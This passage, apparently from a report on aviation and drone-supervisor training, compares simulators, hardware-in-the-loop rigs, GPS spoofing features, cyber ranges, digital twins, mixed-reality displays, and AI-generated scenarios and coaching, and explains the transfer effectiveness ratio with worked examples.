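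| Aid | What it reproduces | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop control-station simulator | The supervisor's screens and commands | Faults in the aircraft's real software and electronics |
| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | The real autopilot and onboard software, reacting to a simulated flight | Real weather, worn parts and poor radio reception |
| Exercise mixing real and simulated aircraft | Real flying conditions, with extra traffic | Dangerous failures of the real aircraft |
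| Full flight simulator | The cockpit, the view outside and some motion | The delays and missing cues of remote work |
| Isolated computer network | Workstations, servers and accounts under attack | The flight itself |
| Virtual or mixed reality | Depth, scale and surroundings | The feel and weight of real equipment |
| Digital copy of an airport or fleet | Positions, schedules and knock-on delays | Anything nobody has entered |

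A supervisor's job is easier to simulate than a pilot's because supervisors work at a screen, so the simulator needs no moving platform. But Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues point out in *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* that a supervisor's data and camera pictures can arrive late or drop out. A simulator should include these delays. If every command takes effect instantly in training, a trainee may later send a real command twice because the first seems to have done nothing.

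### Langley's laboratory and control rooms

The simulator for NASA Langley's remote pilot course is in a laboratory with three hardware-in-the-loop rigs. Each rig contains an autopilot and a small computer like those on the real drone. A mathematical model feeds the autopilot the sensor readings it would get in flight. The autopilot then sends commands to simulated motors, and the model calculates how the drone would move. Engineers built the model from wind-tunnel data on a similar eight-propeller drone.

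The trainee and instructor share one workstation, and an engineer runs the simulation from another. At the instructor's request, the engineer can cut GPS, stop a motor or send another aircraft towards the drone. The engineer also simulates ordinary traffic at two nearby airports, so the approaching aircraft isn't the only other one on the display.

The engineer can also keep the intruder off the control station's map. According to Revesz and colleagues, an aircraft that only radar can detect appears only on the separate airspace display, so a trainee who never looks away from the main screen will miss it.

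For live flights, the course moves to an operations centre with two rooms:

- **First room:** A flight test manager coordinates the flight, and a range safety officer protects people and property. A radar operator checks that the radars work, and an airspace monitor watches for other aircraft.
- **Second room:** The trainee sits with the instructor at a ground control station.

Both rooms have a wall of screens showing the airspace, the landing sites and the trainee's display. The crew talk over a voice system with separate channels for flight calls, safety calls and checklists.

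Langley also used these rooms for the simulated evaluation at the end of the course, with the trainee in one and the simulation director in the other, which made it harder for a trainee to guess from the director's behaviour that something was about to fail. The five trainees completed 50 simulated flights in just over five hours of flying time, about six minutes per flight. They never had to stay alert through an uneventful hour, which is a large part of a supervisor's job.

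#### What the software records

Langley's control-station software, MPATH, modifies an open-source program that Langley's operators already used. It logs the time and on-screen position of each important item, so researchers can combine the log with eye tracking to find out whether a trainee looked at the battery reading before responding. They also ask trainees about workload, trust and awareness after each scenario.

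These records can help an instructor choose the right remedy. A trainee who never looked at a falling battery reading may need a better scanning habit or a louder alarm. One who looked at it for ten seconds and did nothing probably didn't understand it.

*Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight Multi Operator*, by Petty and Ghatas, reports that Langley also changed the software because trainees had trouble spotting motor failures. The developers added a display of the signals going to each motor. This was better than making trainees practise with a display that hid the problem.

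### Several pilots and mixed fleets

Langley later expanded the set-up to seven rigs so that five pilots could fly at once, three in one control room and two in another. Each pilot flew one drone and shared its flight plan through a traffic service. In the most complicated scenario, one pilot made an emergency landing across a colleague's route while a pilot in the other control room had to bring a drone home early.

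The pilots rated the mental demand of this scenario at 3.8 out of 10 on average, slightly less than the 4.1 they gave an ordinary flight with overlapping routes. This doesn't mean that emergencies are easy, because the pilots had few other tasks and flew the same five scenarios in the same order each day for up to four days, so by the last day they knew what to expect.

The exercise revealed faults that a desktop simulation might have missed. A few drones flew into the edge of a forbidden area during automatic emergency landings, and some autopilots skipped waypoints. Warnings from the traffic service also got in the way of the controls, so pilots dismissed them with little time to read them. Instructors should correct this kind of problem before the next session so that trainees do not practise ignoring warnings.

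An exercise can also include real aircraft. In an August 2022 demonstration of delivering water to firefighters, one person at Langley supervised a real drone and a simulated one at the same time. Training with both exposes the supervisor to real wind and radio conditions and lets the instructor safely fail a motor on the simulated drone. Computer-generated aircraft can fill the surrounding airspace without anyone having to fly them.

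Trainees may take more risks with an aircraft they know is simulated. Not telling them which aircraft are simulated would make their decisions more realistic, but the range safety officer would always have to know, and would need a way to stop the exercise without going through the trainee.

### Adding navigation interference

Airline instructors can already add jamming and spoofing to a simulated flight. *Spoofing simulation* (Heinlin, 2026) describes a feature added in June to the Aerowinx Precision Simulator, a desktop simulator of the Boeing 747. The instructor marks an affected area on the map and chooses a false position, a false time or both. The simulator calculates the effects as the aircraft enters and leaves the area. The size of the area can vary at random so that the crew cannot predict exactly when the interference will start.

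| What the instructor selects | What the crew sees |
|---|---|
| False position | The GPS position drifts gradually, and the autopilot may turn the aircraft to correct an error that doesn't exist |
| False low height | The terrain display slowly fills with amber and red, and warnings begin |
| False time | The GPS time jumps at once |
| Jamming only | GPS fails, and the equipment switches to other sources |

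The feature reproduces what happens in a real aircraft when a crew tells the navigation computer to stop using GPS. The false GPS height still reaches the terrain warning system, so the warnings continue. Pilots who think they have turned the receiver off can discover their mistake in a classroom rather than in flight.

Other effects are simulated less completely. The simulated position always drifts, because the simulated receiver smooths out sudden changes. In a real aircraft the position can also jump, as Galvin's did, and crews who had practised only with drift might think a jump meant the receiver was broken.

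The simulator normally produces jamming before and after spoofing. Heinlin says this matches many real flights and suggests that crews can use jamming as a sign that spoofing may follow. But crews could come to expect this warning every time, so instructors should use the option to remove the jamming in some sessions.

The simulator's largest gap is in how it models recovery. Once the simulated aircraft leaves the area, its position and height slowly return to normal, but real receivers can keep false data and fail again an hour or more later. A crew trained only on the simulator could therefore start trusting GPS too soon. An instructor could imitate the later failure by switching the false position on again during the approach.

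A simulator for ground supervisors needs to keep two positions for each drone: its true position and the one its receiver calculates, which may be false. The map and the drone's broadcasts should use the receiver's position, while radar and the camera should use the true one. Before a session, the instructor can list every display and trace where its data comes from. If a display uses the wrong one of the two positions, the trainee may practise with a clue that no real control station would provide.

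### A map that stayed correct

The moving map stayed correct during the experiment with student pilots at Embry-Riddle. Durieux and colleagues acknowledge that this influenced the students' decisions and limited their errors.

Because of this, the results of the experiment probably understate how often students would go wrong in a real aircraft. The effect on training could be worse, because a student who noticed the disagreement, trusted the map and reached the right airport would have been rewarded for a dangerous habit. In a real aircraft, the map would probably use the same false position. The instructor could have covered the map, or explained afterwards why it was right only in the simulator.

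The researchers also left out backup systems and alarms, either of which might have revealed the error, and this made the students' task harder than real flying. Some students did things that would have been very dangerous in a real aircraft, perhaps because they knew they could not get hurt. Because these differences from real flying bias the students' success rate in both directions, nobody can convert it into a rate for real flights.

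### Practice networks and digital copies

A cyber range is a computer network, isolated from the real one, where people practise responding to attacks. A drone delivery company's range might contain copies of the supervisors' workstations, the server that stores flight files and the staff's accounts. A trainee might find that her workstation has frozen, or that a flight file has changed since she approved it. She would have to check the stored plans of her other drones from another workstation.

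Such networks mostly serve computer specialists. A NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, for example, uses one for its annual Locked Shields exercise, in which teams defend the systems of an invented country. Aviation companies would learn more by training supervisors and technicians together. A joint exercise could show them, before a real attack, that the technicians' first step is to shut down a server that the supervisor's backup link also needs.

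A cyber range without a flight simulator attached could also encourage bad habits, because technicians can disconnect any machine without affecting a simulated aircraft. If the two were connected, they would see, for example, a drone lose its link 20 seconds after they disconnected a machine. The range must have no network route to real aircraft, and its screens should look different enough from operational ones that nobody mistakes a training command for a real one.

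A digital twin is a model of an airport or fleet that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. It is most useful for problems that spread. In a digital twin of Haneda, simulated tractors could stop as often as ANA's real ones do while a trainee sends out responders for a whole shift, and then every tractor could stop at once.

A simulated copy of an operating area is only as accurate as its latest update. A model of Tolleson from early on the morning of the two Amazon crashes would not have contained the crane. Supervisors who train on a copy that matches their map may start to assume the map is complete, so instructors should sometimes add an obstacle that the map does not show.

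### Does costlier realism help?

Motion is one of the most expensive kinds of realism in pilot training. Full flight simulators usually stand on six mechanical legs, which tilt and shake the cockpit. *Transfer of Training from a Full-Flight Simulator vs. a High Level Flight* (Sparko, Bürki-Cohen and Go) summarises three earlier studies of whether motion improves training. In each study, some airline pilots trained with the motion on and others with it off, and then all took a test in the same simulator with the motion on.

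The researchers chose manoeuvres in which motion should matter most, such as keeping control when an engine fails during takeoff. They found no differences large enough to matter in operation. This held for new and experienced trainees, and for simulators of a small turboprop and a four-engine jumbo jet.

Six pilots qualified on a twin-engine turboprop after training in a simulator without the legs that move the cabin. Its seats moved up and down and vibrated instead. The pilots and their instructors found the change to the real aircraft easy, but this first trial had no comparison group.

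A weakness of all three studies is that they both trained and tested pilots in simulators. Pilots who trained with motion may have gained little because the platform's motion differs from a real aircraft's, in which case better motion might still help. But the studies are good evidence that a more expensive simulator doesn't necessarily produce better pilots.

The case for simulator motion is even weaker for supervisors, who feel no motion at work. The money seems better spent on linking the displays accurately. A plain desktop simulator that shows the effects of false GPS data on every screen it would reach in real operations would prepare a supervisor better than an elaborate control room where one map stays correct even when the GPS data is false.

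### The transfer effectiveness ratio

Instructors can measure how much real flying time a simulator saves with the transfer effectiveness ratio:

ratio = (time to reach the standard without the simulator − time with it) / hours in the simulator

Suppose trainees normally need 10 hours of real flights to reach the standard, but need only 7 if they first spend 5 hours in a simulator. The ratio is (10 − 7)/5 = 0.6, so each simulator hour saves 0.6 hours of flying. In one early comparison, 11 hours in a ground trainer saved 9 hours in an aircraft, a ratio of about 0.8.

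Simulator training can save money even when the ratio is below 1. If a simulator hour costs $200 and a flight hour $500, the five simulator hours in the example cost $1,000 and save $1,500 of flight time. Simulator training saves money whenever the ratio is higher than the cost of a simulator hour divided by the cost of a flight hour, which is 0.4 here.

The first hours in a simulator usually help most, so Povenmire and Roscoe, in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, looked at how much flying time each additional block of simulator time saves. Suppose a student needs 10 hours of flying without the simulator, 7 after five simulator hours and 6 after ten. The ratio for all ten simulator hours is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4 flying hours saved per simulator hour. If a simulator hour costs $200 and a flying hour costs $500, the programme appears to break even.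 But the second five simulator hours cost $1,000 and save only $500, so the school should stop after the first five.

The ratio can also be negative. If trainees who used the simulator needed 11 hours of real flights instead of 10, they probably learned something in the simulator that they had to unlearn, such as trusting a map that was always correct there.

#### Why rare emergencies are hard to measure

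The formula requires trainees to reach the standard in real flights. This is practical for landings, which a student can repeat ten times in a morning, but nobody can responsibly cause repeated battery failures over a town. Waiting for failures to happen could take thousands of flight hours, and trainees who had not used the simulator would face their first one unprepared.

Researchers can instead test people in a more realistic simulator, as the motion studies did. The result then depends on how closely that simulator resembles real work. If the training and test simulators both leave out the same delay or give the same false clue, trainees will do well in the test but may still fail on a real flight.

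Researchers would need more than 400 supervisors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 90 to 95 percent in the share who handle a lost link correctly. Langley's course had five trainees in total. Response times and skipped steps vary more from person to person than a pass or fail result, so researchers can use them to find useful differences in smaller groups.

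A simulator with a ratio of zero, meaning that it doesn't reduce the number of ordinary flights a supervisor needs, can still be useful for emergency training. It may leave the supervisor much better prepared for a motor failure, which those flights would almost never include.

### Headsets and the FleetScape table

Virtual reality replaces everything the user sees with a simulated scene, while mixed reality adds simulated objects to the real room. Either could let a ramp worker practise walking around a stopped tractor without closing a service road.

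The US Air Force used headsets extensively in an experimental pilot course. Thirteen students graduated in 2018 after about six months, roughly half the usual time. The course also changed the syllabus and gave students more freedom to practise, so the headsets alone do not explain the shorter training time.

A headset could help supervisors see how high drones are and what is between them. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a mixed-reality table that shows a miniature city with drones flying around its buildings. The supervisor can turn the city, zoom in on a drone, change its route or fly it by hand using its camera. A flat map and a list of alerts float beside the table.

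Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, used it to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. Each session lasted seven minutes. The researchers paused it three times, hid the display and asked questions such as which drones had stopped and why.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0–1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
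| Awareness of the inspection's progress (0–1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots could supervise five to ten drones effectively, with a limit of around ten. The pilots' awareness scores suggest a lower limit. Almost all the decline in their awareness of the drones' condition occurred between five and ten drones, with very little beyond ten. The pilots still kept ten drones working productively, so output alone would not have revealed the decline.

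Output may have fallen with 15 drones partly because little work was left, since together they inspected about 480 of the 532 available points. These averages are all rough because they come from only six pilots.

The pilots mostly liked the table, and several said it helped them understand where the drones were. But the experiment did not compare it with an ordinary screen, so the pilots might have done as well with a good flat map. It also did not test whether practising with the table made anyone better at supervising real drones. People also accept risks in training that they would refuse at work. One pilot said he would be comfortable with five drones in the real world and would try 15 only in a simulator.

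### AI-made scenarios and coaching

Langley's engineers had to create the emergency scenarios themselves. An AI model could draft 50 versions of a lost-link exercise in minutes, with different weather, routes and distractions. This would make it easier to offer the varied practice that helped pilots in the Delft experiment.

Someone would still have to check the drafts. A scenario might change a drone's position on the map but not in its broadcasts, which would give the trainee the same kind of accidental clue as the Embry-Riddle map did. Software could catch some of these mistakes by checking that all the displays that depend on GPS change together. An instructor should then fly the scenario before a trainee does.

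Engineers have already used AI to search for difficult situations. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program runs a simulation many times, changing details such as how other aircraft move, to find the most likely ways for a system to fail. Researchers used it to find near-collisions in simulations of ACAS X, a newer collision-avoidance system developed for the FAA. They were testing the system, so their work doesn't show that people learn more from scenarios found this way. But a training department could use the same method to find the combinations of faults that its supervisors are most likely to face without a good stored plan.

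A 2022 randomised trial led from McGill University in Canada tested AI coaching in surgery, with 70 medical students practising the removal of a simulated brain tumour. Students who got feedback from an AI tutor scored higher than those taught remotely by a human expert. However, the same kind of software gave both the feedback and the scores, which favoured the students it had coached. The McGill group later reported that AI coaching had made students safer in some respects but also, unintentionally, slower and less efficient.

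A coach for drone supervisors could go wrong in a similar way. If it used Langley's eye-tracking records to reward trainees for checking every display often, they might learn to move their eyes between displays without taking anything in. A fair test would give coached and uncoached supervisors a new emergency several weeks later, with the coach switched off, and have instructors grade the recordings without knowing who had been coached.
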